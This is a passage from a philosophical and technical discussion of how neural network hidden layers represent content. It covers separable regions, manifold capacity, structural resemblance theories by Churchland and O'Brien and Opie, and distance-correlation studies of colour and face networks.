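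If there are ten inputs, five from each class, and one member of class 2 falls in region 1 by mistake, region 1 receives six inputs and region 2 receives four. These counts are invented, although Azhar's own illustration also has ten inputs, one of them misplaced.

| Class | Region | Proportion of inputs | Proportion expected by chance | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.37 |
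| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.3) ≈ −0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.2) = 0.40 |

Region 1 therefore means "class 1", and the one member of class 2 in it is an error. The four contributions add up to about 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for a network that sorted all ten inputs correctly.

In this example, counting the patterns in each region would have given the same contents. The two methods can give different contents when one class is rare. Suppose that 10 inputs in 100 belong to class 1 and all of them land in region 1, along with 15 of the 90 that belong to class 2. Most of the patterns in region 1 then come from class 2, but class 1 contributes 0.2 bits and class 2 about −0.09, so the region means "class 1". That seems right, since a smoke alarm can signal fire even if burnt toast sets it off most of the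 time.

The same network can have different numbers of clusters and polytopes. The exclusive-or network has three clusters but only two polytopes, because (0,0) and (2,1) lie on the same side of the line. A polytope is also usually much larger than the region its patterns occupy. When Townsend gave a colour network with two hidden units up to 100,000 random inputs, the resulting patterns spread across the whole activation space, most densely at its edges. Many of these inputs probably correspond to no real surface. On Azhar's account, a random input that falls in the green polytope activates a state meaning "green", and the network will answer "green". On Shea's account, the input may fall in no cluster and so represent nothing. Azhar's account predicts the output better, but Shea's seems better at distinguishing a network that has recognised something from one that has merely responded.

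Townsend, crediting Opie, objects to both that networks transform individual activation patterns, not regions. If content is supposed to help cause the output, it has to belong to something that takes part in the processing. One reply is to treat talk of regions as shorthand for saying that every pattern in a region is a vehicle with the same content. Shea and Azhar assign content to the regions themselves, but they could accept this amendment with little change to their views.

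The amended view still has difficulty with patterns near the boundary. If the exclusive-or network has a sigmoid output unit, a pattern 0.02 beyond the boundary produces an output of 0.51, while a pattern 2 beyond it produces 0.99. Both patterns are in the same polytope, but the network responds to them differently. The claim that patterns in the same region have the same content fits a network whose outputs are treated only as yes or no. Churchland, and O'Brien and Opie, allow content to vary within a region, so the patterns for a borderline red and a typical red can represent slightly different things.

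### What makes patterns separable

None of this explains how a hidden layer comes to have separable patterns. Part of the answer is simply the number of units. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat boundary can split a set of points into two groups. For P points in N dimensions, the number is

2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane. With special alignments, there are fewer possible splits.

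The four inputs of exclusive-or are four points in two dimensions, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that a line can produce. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and the two that no line can produce are exclusive-or and its reverse. In three dimensions the formula gives all 16. A network could therefore solve the problem by keeping x1 and x2 and adding a third unit that is active only when both are on. The network described earlier instead merged two of the four inputs into one point.

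The proportion of labellings that are separable falls quickly once there are many more points than dimensions. It is exactly half when P = 2(N + 1), or eight inputs for three hidden units. For the 523 spectra in the colour network's data set, the formula gives at most about 47 million separable labellings out of roughly 10^157. A three-unit layer will practically never separate the colours by chance, so if the spectra of each colour end up on their own side of a plane, training has done something substantial.

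With 522 hidden units, by contrast, a flat boundary could produce every possible labelling of the 523 spectra, including a random one. Separability is then almost no evidence of what the network has learned. Ostojic and Fusi describe the same trade-off for recordings of brain activity. A readout can learn almost any split of random patterns spread over many dimensions, but it generalises poorly. It generalises well when the patterns vary along a single dimension, but can then learn little besides the one task.

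Large networks have many units and very many inputs, so it isn't obvious which side of this trade-off they are on. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, studied four classifiers, each with four layers of 1,024 units. For each category they approximated the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all of the category's patterns. Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not touch. No pattern in any layer of the four networks lay inside another category's hull.

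This result is weaker than separability, so it supports the conventional story less than it seems to. The four exclusive-or inputs form a square, and the hull of each category is one of its diagonals. No corner lies on the other category's diagonal, but the diagonals cross, so no line can separate the categories. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the hulls overlapped, which they considered computationally infeasible. They also found that no pattern lay inside the hull formed by the other members of its own category, so lying outside another category's hull is only weak evidence that the categories are separable. All four networks passed the test, including one that classified only 46.6% of new photographs correctly.

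Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky introduced a better measure in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2018), one that counts whole categories and accounts for how much room each occupies. They call the set of all patterns that one category produces a manifold. Manifold capacity is the largest number of categories per unit for which a flat boundary can typically separate the "yes" manifolds from the "no" manifolds when each category is assigned to "yes" or "no" at random. If each category produced just one pattern, the capacity would be 2, in line with Cover's result for large layers, and it falls as the patterns within each category spread out.

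Two properties of the manifolds largely determine how much lower. The radius, R, measures how far a category's patterns spread around their centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The dimension, D, measures how many directions they spread in. Both give most weight to the patterns that limit where a boundary can go. For randomly placed manifolds, when D is large and R is not too small, capacity is roughly

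(1 + 1/R²) / D

In an invented example, a layer has 1,000 units, and its categories have a radius of 1 and a dimension of 100. The capacity is about 0.02, enough for 20 categories. Halving the radius raises it to 0.05, enough for 50 categories, while halving the dimension instead raises it to 0.04, enough for 40.

Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky applied the measure to image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020). In trained networks, including AlexNet, capacity rose from the early layers to the late ones as the manifolds became smaller and lower-dimensional and their centres became less correlated. The same networks with random weights showed little of this improvement, so it came from training and not from the design alone. If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors, each category can shrink almost to a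 point, which researchers call neural collapse.

More recent work extends the measure. In *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2025), Mignacco, Chou and Chung let the readout's boundary change with context instead of limiting it to a single flat surface. Their version detects changes in early layers that the original measure misses. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), Chou, Le, Wang and Chung followed manifolds through training and found that they untangle as a network learns features, and that changes in their geometry reveal distinct stages and strategies of learning.

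These measures supply some of what separability alone lacked. A small radius is close to what Shea means by a cluster, and it gives a new input from a familiar category a better chance of falling on the right side of the boundary. But capacity is an average over random ways of grouping the categories, most of which would be useless. It indicates how many sorting tasks a readout could learn from the layer, and two layers with the same capacity could still differ in how well they support the task the network was trained on.

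### A property of the whole set

Separability is a property of a set of patterns rather than of any single pattern. In the exclusive-or network, removing the bend in h2 moves only the pattern (0,0), but no boundary can then isolate (1,0). Cover's formula counts the splits of a set, and the centres, radii and dimensions of manifolds also describe many patterns together.

The dispute with O'Brien and Opie is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both sides explain categorisation by patterns taken collectively, and both deny that a pattern's content is just the sum of what its units stand for. The distances among a layer's patterns determine which splits are possible, because they fix everything about the patterns' arrangement except its position and orientation. But many different arrangements allow the same splits, and researchers have changed a network's arrangement without harming its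 performance. O'Brien and Opie need the further claim that the relations among patterns mirror relations in the task domain. A defender of separable regions can accept that this resemblance sometimes appears but treat it as a by-product.

O'Brien and Opie object to the conventional story for a different reason. They accept that networks categorise correctly because they divide up their activation spaces, but they think the story leaves out how the hidden patterns are produced. On their definition, a process counts as computation only if the contents of representations shape its course. The weights leading into the hidden layer determine where every pattern falls, so O'Brien and Opie call hidden patterns "the products, not the source, of processing". An account that mentions only these patterns leaves connectionism open to the old charge that networks merely associate one idea with another.

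The complaint is fair for the first half of the network, and it matches the gap in Shea's explanation of why the leaf lands among the greens. It has less force for the second half, where the hidden pattern is the input and helps cause the answer. O'Brien and Opie concede in a footnote that physical relations among hidden patterns bear on later processing. The complaint also applies to their own view, because if hidden patterns come too late to shape the processing that produces them, so does any resemblance between those patterns and the task.

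## The view that activation patterns together resemble the task domain

In 1998, Churchland proposed that different networks are alike in the relative positions of their activation patterns. O'Brien and Opie built on this idea in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004). They accept that the patterns for different categories fall in separable regions. They add that the distances among the patterns mirror relations in the task domain, and that this resemblance enables a network to do its task.

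### Churchland's prototypes

A prototype is an average. For a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex, the female prototype is

prototype = (sum of the hidden patterns for all the women) / (number of those patterns)

No real photograph has to produce the exact pattern of a prototype. According to Townsend, Churchland held that the distance between two prototypes reflects how alike the two categories are, and that a pattern's distance from its own category's prototype reflects how unusual that example is. A pattern halfway between the male and female prototypes stands for a face of ambiguous sex.

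Churchland imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. Joining each network's four prototypes with straight lines gives a solid with four corners. The two solids differ in position and orientation, but they have the same shape, and the McCoy corner is in the same place relative to the other corners in both. Churchland used this example to answer Fodor and Lepore, who had asked what two differently wired networks could have in common. He thought there would generally be only one way to fit the solids together, so nobody would need to know beforehand which corner was which. That is only true of irregular shapes. If all four prototypes were equally far apart, any corner would fit any other, and nobody could tell the McCoys from the Wilsons by shape alone.

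Churchland also proposed a formula for how similar two such shapes are:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

AB is the distance between prototypes A and B in one network, A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other, and the average covers every pair of prototypes. Invented distances for three prototypes show a problem with this measure.

| Network | AB | AC | BC | Similarity to network 1 |
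|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.93 |

Network 2 has the same shape as network 1 but is twice the size. In network 3, C has moved closer to B than to A, which changes how the categories relate to each other, yet network 3 gets the higher score. Townsend compared the formula with a method by Laakso and Cottrell that correlates the two lists of distances and so ignores overall size. He found that the two methods could disagree, and preferred the correlation.

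### What counts as a resemblance

Churchland uses his solids to compare one network with another. The claim that a network resembles its task domain requires a definition of resemblance between activation patterns and things that are not activation patterns. O'Brien and Opie define it using sets in *Radical Connectionism*.

Let V be a set of representing vehicles, such as the activation patterns of a hidden layer, and let O be a set of represented objects. Let R be a set of relations among the vehicles, and R′ a set of relations among the objects. The system (V, R) has a second-order resemblance to the system (O, R′) if at least some vehicles map one-to-one to objects, and at least some relations in R map one-to-one to relations in R′, so that whenever mapped vehicles stand in a mapped relation, the corresponding objects stand in the corresponding relation. For example, if v1 and v2 map to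 o1 and o2, and r maps to r′, then r(v1, v2) must imply r′(o1, o2).

The exclusive-or network meets this definition if the objects are the possible numbers of active inputs (zero, one and two), because a higher h1 always goes with a higher number.

A different choice of relation gives a different result. The mapping fails if "lies farther from" among patterns has to correspond to "differs more from" among numbers. The pattern for two active inputs lies farther from the pattern for one (about 1.41) than the pattern for none does (exactly 1), but the numbers two and zero differ equally from one.

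O'Brien and Opie acknowledge that the definition is weak. How weak it is depends on what the theorist can choose. Suppose the three distances between three patterns are all different, and so are the three degrees of similarity between three things. If the theorist can choose which pattern goes with which thing, some pairing will always give more similar things closer patterns.

A trained network removes most of that freedom, because each pattern is paired with the input that produced it. Three patterns have three distances between them, which can be ordered in six ways. If every order were equally likely, the right one would occur by chance one time in six. Four patterns have six distances and 720 possible orders, and five patterns have ten distances and about 3.6 million possible orders. A complete match among five colours would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, provided that the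 theorist also chose in advance which relations among colours to look for.

*Radical Connectionism* distinguishes structural resemblance, which depends on physical relations among the vehicles, from functional resemblance, in which causal relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the objects they represent. For example, if the state for lightning tended to cause the state for thunder, the two states would functionally resemble the weather, whatever their intrinsic properties. O'Brien and Opie reject functional resemblance for neural networks because they want content to depend on what the patterns are like rather than on what they cause.

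The definition doesn't require the members of O to be physical. They could be logical formulas, with consistency as one of the relations. O'Brien and Opie use NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English text, as an example because its domain is fairly abstract, consisting of permissible correspondences between letters and sounds. They argue that variations in the activity of its 80 hidden units mirror variations in those correspondences. Their evidence is the same clustering tree that Shea uses. The tree groups patterns by closeness, so it suits a theory about clusters as well as a theory about distances.

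In *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (2004), a thesis supervised by O'Brien and Opie, Simms disputes that all mental representation works by resemblance. He argues that states that resemble nothing are better at representing abstract properties, combining with other representations and keeping track of one individual through change. A name, for example, helps us keep track of someone because it usually stays the same as their face ages. Simms concludes that a good theory of cognition allows for both kinds of representation.

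### Analog computation

A resemblance could exist without doing anything. O'Brien and Opie's reason for thinking that it does something comes from their account of computation.

O'Brien and Opie reject two common accounts of computation, and their own lies between them. The narrower one limits computation to manipulating symbols by rules, as a digital computer does, which leaves out the analog computers described in computer science textbooks of the 1950s and 1960s. The broader one counts any physical process that implements a function, which would make digestion a computation. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that digestion implements some computation, but replies that this isn't what makes it digestion, whereas a mind is a mind because of the computation it implements. O'Brien and Opie answer that the concept of computation was supposed to separate intelligent systems from everything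 else, and can't do so if everything computes.

They therefore require the contents of representations to shape the process. In a digital computer this happens indirectly. The machine responds only to the form of its symbols, which do not resemble what they represent, and people design the rules so that the results make sense. An analog computer needs no such rules, because its states physically resemble what they represent.

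Their example is a graph of a moving object's velocity. Suppose a car speeds up steadily from 0 to 20 metres per second over 10 seconds. Drawn with 1 centimetre for each second and 1 centimetre for every 2 metres per second, the graph is a straight line that rises 10 centimetres over a width of 10 centimetres. The triangle under it has an area of 50 square centimetres. Each square centimetre represents 2 metres of travel, so the car has gone 100 metres. The slope of the line gives the car's acceleration, 2 metres per second squared. Measuring the graph gives the right answers because lengths on the paper are proportional to times and velocities on the road.

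O'Brien and Opie think that a neural network, unlike a digital computer, doesn't separate data from the rules for processing them, since the weights that store what it has learned also do the processing. Training changes the hidden activation patterns until together they resemble the task domain, rather than supplying rules for handling them. The patterns' effects on later layers then depend on their physical form. O'Brien and Opie conclude that structural resemblance ties content to "the very properties that power the computational and behavioural capacities of connectionist networks".

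A scientific theory of content has to explain how a physical state can be about something without assuming that it already has a meaning. *Radical Connectionism* finds only two relations that could do this, causation and resemblance. Digital symbols don't resemble anything, so philosophers who thought of the mind as a digital computer turned to causation. O'Brien and Opie argue that resemblance is the better candidate if processing in neural networks depends on the form of the representations. O'Brien had already argued in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content* (1998) that a dynamical view of networks commits connectionists to a resemblance theory.

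This argument has a gap, because a process can depend on the physical form of its inputs without depending on any resemblance. An American vending machine identifies coins by physical properties such as size, but the sizes don't mirror the values, since a dime is smaller than a nickel and worth twice as much. An output unit likewise responds to the physical form of a hidden pattern, by taking a weighted sum of its activations. The analogy with the graph doesn't settle whether it also matters that the pattern belongs to a set that resembles the task domain.

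### The face network

Churchland, and later O'Brien and Opie, illustrated the view with a face-recognition network that Cottrell and Fleming developed around 1990. Its input layer is a 64-by-64 grid of units, one for each pixel of a photograph, and each unit encodes one of 256 levels of grey. One of the eight output units signals whether the photograph shows a face, one signals "male" and one signals "female". The other five give the person's name as an arbitrary five-digit binary code.

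O'Brien and Opie say the hidden layer has 80 units. Townsend gives 256 when he describes the network, but uses 80 in the networks he builds to match it. The correct number is more likely to be 80, and 256 may come from confusing the number of hidden units with the number of grey levels.

The training set had 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 photographs without faces. The trained network made no mistakes on these.

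| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identifying new photographs of the 11 people | 98% |
| Telling faces from other scenes, in entirely new photographs | 100% |
| Telling male from female, in photographs of new people | about 80% |

A cluster analysis of the hidden patterns found nested regions. The patterns for faces were separate from those for other scenes. The face region was divided into male and female parts, and within each part, patterns for photographs of the same person were close together. O'Brien and Opie say that similar faces produce nearby patterns, and that distances in activation space therefore preserve the relations among faces that people use to judge likeness and sex.

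This reading fits the finding that each hidden unit responds most strongly to a blurred whole face, which Churchland calls a holon, rather than to a part such as a nose or chin. Each of the 80 values in a pattern therefore measures some overall likeness, so it is natural to look for content in how patterns compare.

The regions are weaker evidence than they look. Gender was among the outputs, and as Townsend points out, a network trained to distinguish male from female has to divide its activation space accordingly. Some of the nesting also follows from the labels. If all the patterns for men lie on one side of a boundary, the patterns for any particular man must lie there too.

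Even without the labels, a boundary between the male and female training photographs would be unremarkable. The training set produces 77 points in an 80-dimensional space, and by Cover's formula, a flat boundary can divide that few points into any two groups, unless the points are specially aligned. It could equally well separate photographs taken on Mondays from the rest. The 80% accuracy on new people is better evidence that the hidden layer had learned something general about male and female faces.

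The distances between patterns could resemble relations among photographs better than relations among faces. Cottrell trained the network to reproduce its input photographs before training it to sort and name them. To rebuild 4,096 pixels from 80 numbers, a hidden layer has to keep whatever varies most from one photograph to the next, which can include the lighting, the hair and the angle of the head. Two photographs of different people in the same light might then produce closer patterns than two photographs of one person in different lights. The cluster analysis can't rule out a closer resemblance to relations among photographs, because it groups the patterns without comparing their distances with anyone's judgements of which faces look alike.

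### The colour network

The colour network is a clearer case, partly because it has only three hidden units, so its whole activation space can be plotted. The 523 spectra come from the cards of the Munsell Book of Color, a standard set for testing colour perception. Laakso and Cottrell's original network assigned over 90% of them to the correct category out of the five.

The correct outputs for this network don't encode which colours are alike. If the correct answer is (1,0,0,0,0) for a red card, (0,1,0,0,0) for a green card and (0,0,0,0,1) for a purple card, any two of these answers are √2 apart. When the card is red, training penalises the network equally for answering "green" or "purple". So if the activation patterns for red end up closer to those for purple than to those for green, the labels can't be the reason. This makes the colour network a better test of resemblance than the face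 network, whose labels included gender.

O'Brien and Opie say that the hidden patterns resemble the spectra to which the network responds, in that physical similarities and differences among the patterns correspond to similarities and differences among the spectra. Taken literally, this resemblance can't be what the hidden layer contributes, because the input layer already has it. The activity of the 61 input units is the spectrum, wavelength by wavelength, so distances between input patterns match distances between spectra perfectly. By this measure, a hidden layer could do no better than copy its input.

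The claim is more interesting if the domain is colour as people see it. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and both look green. The network's task is to judge colours as a normal human observer would, so a useful hidden layer should give such surfaces similar activation patterns even though their spectra differ. O'Brien and Opie move towards this reading later in the same paper, where they describe the network as turning spectra into a map of colour categories. But their theory allows a network to resemble only some aspects of its domain, and it doesn't specify in advance which ones the network should resemble. The neighbour relations among hues might also come partly from the spectra, since surfaces with neighbouring hues often reflect similar light.

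### What distances add to separable regions

A small invented example shows how this view differs from the view that separable regions are enough. Suppose a face network has only two hidden units. Its male prototype is (0.8, 0.2), its female prototype is (0.2, 0.8), and the boundary between the two regions is the line where both units are equally active.

| Hidden pattern | Distance from male prototype | Distance from female prototype | Signed distance from boundary |
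|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The patterns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) lie in the same region. On the resemblance view, (0.8, 0.2) represents a typical man and (0.6, 0.4) a man whose face is somewhat closer to a typical woman's. A defender of separable regions could say the same by allowing degrees, since the two patterns lie at different distances from the boundary.

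The patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9) are harder for that defender to tell apart. Both lie exactly on the boundary, so they have the same effect on any output unit that uses it. On the resemblance view, (0.5, 0.5) stands for a face halfway between a typical man's and a typical woman's, while (0.9, 0.9) stands for a face equally unlike both. Another output unit, such as the one for a person's name, might use this difference. If no later unit does, the resemblance view gives the two patterns different contents even though the network treats them the same way.

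Churchland's description of ambiguous faces also assumes that the midpoint between the male and female prototypes lies on the boundary. It does in this example, but training doesn't guarantee it. A boundary could pass closer to the male prototype and still separate every training photograph, and the network would then classify the halfway face as female with high confidence.

Distances between regions also matter on this view. If we swapped the green and purple regions of the colour network and adjusted the output weights so that every card still got the right answer, Shea would say that the clusters had kept their meanings. For O'Brien and Opie, the patterns for red would now be related to the patterns for green as red is to purple. The network would sort the cards just as well, but it would resemble the domain less, or in a different way.

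### The difficulty about timing

Hidden patterns, and any resemblance among them, cannot guide the step that produces them, because they don't exist until that step has occurred. By O'Brien and Opie's own definition, the step therefore counts as computation only if the content of some other representation guides it.

A related problem is that a hidden layer holds only one pattern at a time. While the pattern for a red card is active, the patterns for purple and green cards are absent. A later unit can respond to where the current pattern lies, but not to its distance from an earlier one. O'Brien and Opie accept that resemblance among activation patterns is spread out over time, so they look for a resemblance in the weights, which are all present whenever the network is running and which fix the arrangement of the patterns.

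Many connectionists said that the weights represent a network's long-term knowledge. In 1997, Ramsey challenged them to show what this claim adds. He argued that in a conventional program, a particular structure encodes a particular command, so a rule such as "if the card is red, print R" is stored in an identifiable place and applied at an identifiable moment. In a trained network, every weight helps to produce many different answers, and no single weight encodes any step. O'Brien and Opie quote him as saying that the know-how is "superimposed on all the weights". Ramsey concluded that there is no need to see the weights as representations. He recommended giving up the claim that networks compute and describing them instead as dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to mathematical laws.

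### Resemblance in the weights

The 20 colour networks with uncorrelated weights seem at first to support Ramsey, because full sets of weights with nothing obvious in common are unlikely all to have some simple relation to the same task. O'Brien and Opie responded by looking at smaller groups of weights. They call the list of weights leading into one hidden unit its fan-in. Each fan-in in the colour network has 61 weights, one for each wavelength, so it can go on the same kind of graph as a spectrum.

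They trained further networks, again with three hidden units, on a simpler version of the task that had about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue. Then they plotted each unit's fan-in beside the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, one unit's fan-in has much the same shape as the average red spectrum, and the other two fan-ins resemble the average green and blue spectra.

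The shape matters because a hidden unit's weighted sum, leaving out the bias, is the dot product of the input and the fan-in. Other things being equal, the dot product is larger when the input matches the weights more closely. For example, if there were only three wavelengths (short, medium and long), a "red" unit might have the fan-in (0.1, 0.2, 0.9).

| Surface | Reflected light | Dot product |
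|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.77 |
| Green | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| White | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.08 |

The unit responds more to the red surface than to the green one because its weights have the shape of a red spectrum. Each of the three hidden units therefore acts as a filter, and the hidden pattern records how well the input matches each one. O'Brien and Opie conclude that "representational content is in the driver's seat", meaning that the resemblance between the weights and the average spectra guides the step from input to hidden pattern.

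This answers Ramsey's point about superposition for the networks they studied. A single weight has no meaning by itself, but the 61 weights of a fan-in together act as a filter. The filters also link the two kinds of resemblance. Before the activation function, the difference between two hidden patterns is the difference between their spectra, passed through the three filters. The filters therefore determine which differences between spectra become distances in activation space and which disappear.

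The white surface in the table excites the "red" unit most of all, which is a reason not to read too much into the match. Changing the fan-in to (−0.4, −0.4, 0.9) would correct this, giving 0.60 for red, −0.22 for green and 0.09 for white. The corrected fan-in still rises towards the long wavelengths, so it still looks roughly like a red spectrum. But it works because it responds to how red differs from other colours, rather than to what the average red is like.

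Backpropagation also makes some resemblance between first-layer weights and inputs likely. Each time the network processes an example, the fan-in of a hidden unit changes by

change = −(learning rate) × (the unit's share of the error) × (the input)

so every change is a multiple of some input spectrum. A trained fan-in is therefore its random starting values plus a mixture of the training spectra. If reds mostly push a unit's weights up while the contributions of other colours roughly cancel out, the fan-in will come to look like an average red. O'Brien and Opie could welcome this as an explanation of how networks acquire the resemblance. A sceptic could call it a trace left by the learning rule, and ask for evidence that the shape matters beyond the arithmetic of the weights.

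O'Brien and Opie judge the match by looking at plotted curves, and their task favours a match because it has three colours and three hidden units. The original network has five colours but only three hidden units, so it can't have one fan-in for each colour. Where the match does hold, a hidden unit whose fan-in is shaped like the average red spectrum is a red detector, or close to one. The account of the weights then relies on the kind of individually meaningful unit that the account of activation patterns was meant to avoid.

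The account fails even for the simple exclusive-or network. Both of its hidden units have the fan-in (1, 1). The two inputs that require a 1 average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do the two that require a 0. Each fan-in has exactly the same shape as both averages, so by this test the resemblance is perfect. But the resemblance can't explain how the network tells the categories apart, because their averages are identical. The hidden units differ only in their biases, and the network separates the categories through that difference and the nonlinearity of the ReLU.

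Townsend came to a similar conclusion about larger networks. He found the account promising but difficult to apply to all networks, because they vary so much and can be so complex. Depth is one difficulty. In a network with several hidden layers, the fan-in of a unit in the third layer lists its connections to units in the second, which don't correspond to wavelengths or pixels, so there is no average spectrum to plot beside the weights. Interpreting the weights would first require working out what the second layer represents, which the weights were supposed to help explain.

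Ramsey later became more sympathetic to resemblance. Artiga lists a 2007 work by Ramsey, along with O'Brien and Opie's 2004 chapter, among defences of the idea that representations exploit structural correspondences. Artiga also quotes Gualtiero Piccinini, who wrote in 2018 of "an emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive explanation is structural. Philosophers who agree that representation is structural can still disagree about whether the hidden layers of trained networks contain representations.

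## Does the arrangement of activation patterns match the task?

If O'Brien and Opie are right, the distances among a trained network's hidden patterns should correspond to relations in its task domain. Networks trained on the same task should also have similar arrangements, because they would all resemble the same thing. Researchers began by measuring this similarity between networks, which is easier because it doesn't require first deciding what structure the domain has.

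### Distance correlation

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a measure of agreement in reply to Fodor and Lepore. It takes four steps:

1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the hidden pattern that each input produces.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 627 inputs give 196,251 distances.
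3. List the two networks' distances in the same order, starting with the distance between inputs 1 and 2.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

If the lists are d and e, with averages d̄ and ē, the correlation is

r = Σ(di − d̄)(ei − ē) / √(Σ(di − d̄)² · Σ(ei − ē)²)

A value of 1 means the distances rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A negative value means inputs close together in one network tend to be far apart in the other. This measure can be called distance correlation, though statisticians also use that name for a different measure.

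Distance correlation handles the three invented networks from earlier better than Churchland's formula. It gives a score of 1 to the network with the same shape as the first but twice the size, and only 0.5 to the one whose categories had moved relative to one another.

The measure also can't detect some differences in shape, because adding the same amount to every distance leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, distances of 13, 14 and 15 correlate perfectly with distances of 3, 4 and 5, although the first three form a nearly equilateral triangle and the second three a right-angled one.

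### Colour networks with different inputs and sizes

Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on their five-colour networks, using 627 Munsell cards in all. To imitate species with different sense organs, they prepared the inputs in four ways:

- The "real" encoding gave the brightness at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of those values as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units.
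- The "gaussian" encoding spread each value over five units as a bump of activity.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the spectrum and gave only the card's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input unit per digit.

The list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds first and 120 yellows next, so a card's number was a clue to its category.

They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding had distance correlations above 0.87 with one another. The correlations were above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between those networks and the ones with the sequential encoding.

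A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks that shared an encoding was 0.934, but the correlation between hidden and input patterns was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one. The hidden layers had therefore rearranged their inputs in much the same way, whatever their size. Laakso and Cottrell's longer 2000 article gives similar figures, and Townsend got similar results when he repeated its experiments.

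The agreement across encodings is less impressive because some of the inputs were already similar. The real and gaussian inputs had a distance correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The sequential encoding is a harder test, because its inputs were almost unrelated to the others. In the second experiment, the agreement between networks with the real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3, although they had learned the same five labels. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training was the likely cause. Another possibility is that the labels don't determine the arrangement, and that networks trained on spectra agree partly because they receive similar inputs.

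Clustering alone could also produce a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that cards of the same colour all produce the same hidden pattern, so that about a fifth of the distances are zero. Suppose too that the distances between different colours vary at random, with a standard deviation of 15% of their average, and that this variation is unrelated between networks. The distance correlation would still be about 0.9, because the same pairs of cards would have zero distance in both networks. Shea could explain such a result by clusters alone, regardless of where each network put them.

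### Hue, lightness and saturation

Townsend dealt with this problem by also comparing networks' prototypes, which leaves out the distances within categories. He trained six groups of colour networks, 660 in total, each with between 2 and 25 hidden units. Each group learned to sort Munsell colour cards by either hue, value (lightness) or chroma (saturation). Three groups used the 627 cards that Laakso and Cottrell had used, measured at 61 wavelengths. The other three used 1,269 cards, which included five intermediate hues and were measured at 421 wavelengths.

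The figures below are average distance correlations for each group.

| Task | Cards | Between networks, all patterns | Between networks, prototypes | Input with hidden, all patterns | Input with hidden, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hues | 627 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 8 lightness levels | 627 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 7 saturation levels | 627 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
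| 10 hues | 1,269 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 8 lightness levels | 1,269 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 7 saturation levels | 1,269 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The prototypes agree at 0.92 or more in every group, so these networks share both the clusters and the relative positions of their categories. This is evidence that the arrangement of clusters is not arbitrary.

Townsend also compared networks that had learned different tasks from the same cards. Agreement between hue and lightness networks was only 0.17 for the smaller set of cards and 0.07 for the larger. It was 0.33 and 0.37 between lightness and saturation networks, and 0.57 and 0.40 between hue and saturation networks. The inputs were identical, so the differences must have come from the task. Changing the inputs had much less effect. Agreement was 0.90 between networks that sorted 61-value spectra into five hues and networks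 that sorted 421-value spectra into ten, measured on the cards they had in common. This is the best evidence in the thesis that training shapes the arrangement to suit the task.

Even within a category, the patterns had partly the same arrangement in different networks, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.81. The labels don't require this, since a network only has to label a red card as red. But distances within categories also correlated with those in the input layer, at 0.37 to 0.61, so the networks may have preserved some of the input's arrangement.

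The networks that agreed most with each other were not the most accurate. The saturation networks had the most consistent prototypes, with a correlation of 0.98, but misclassified 13% to 19% of new cards. The five-hue networks had the least consistent prototypes and classified more than 99% of new cards correctly. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to refute anything, but a high correlation is not a sign that a network has mastered its task.

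### The match with human colour judgements

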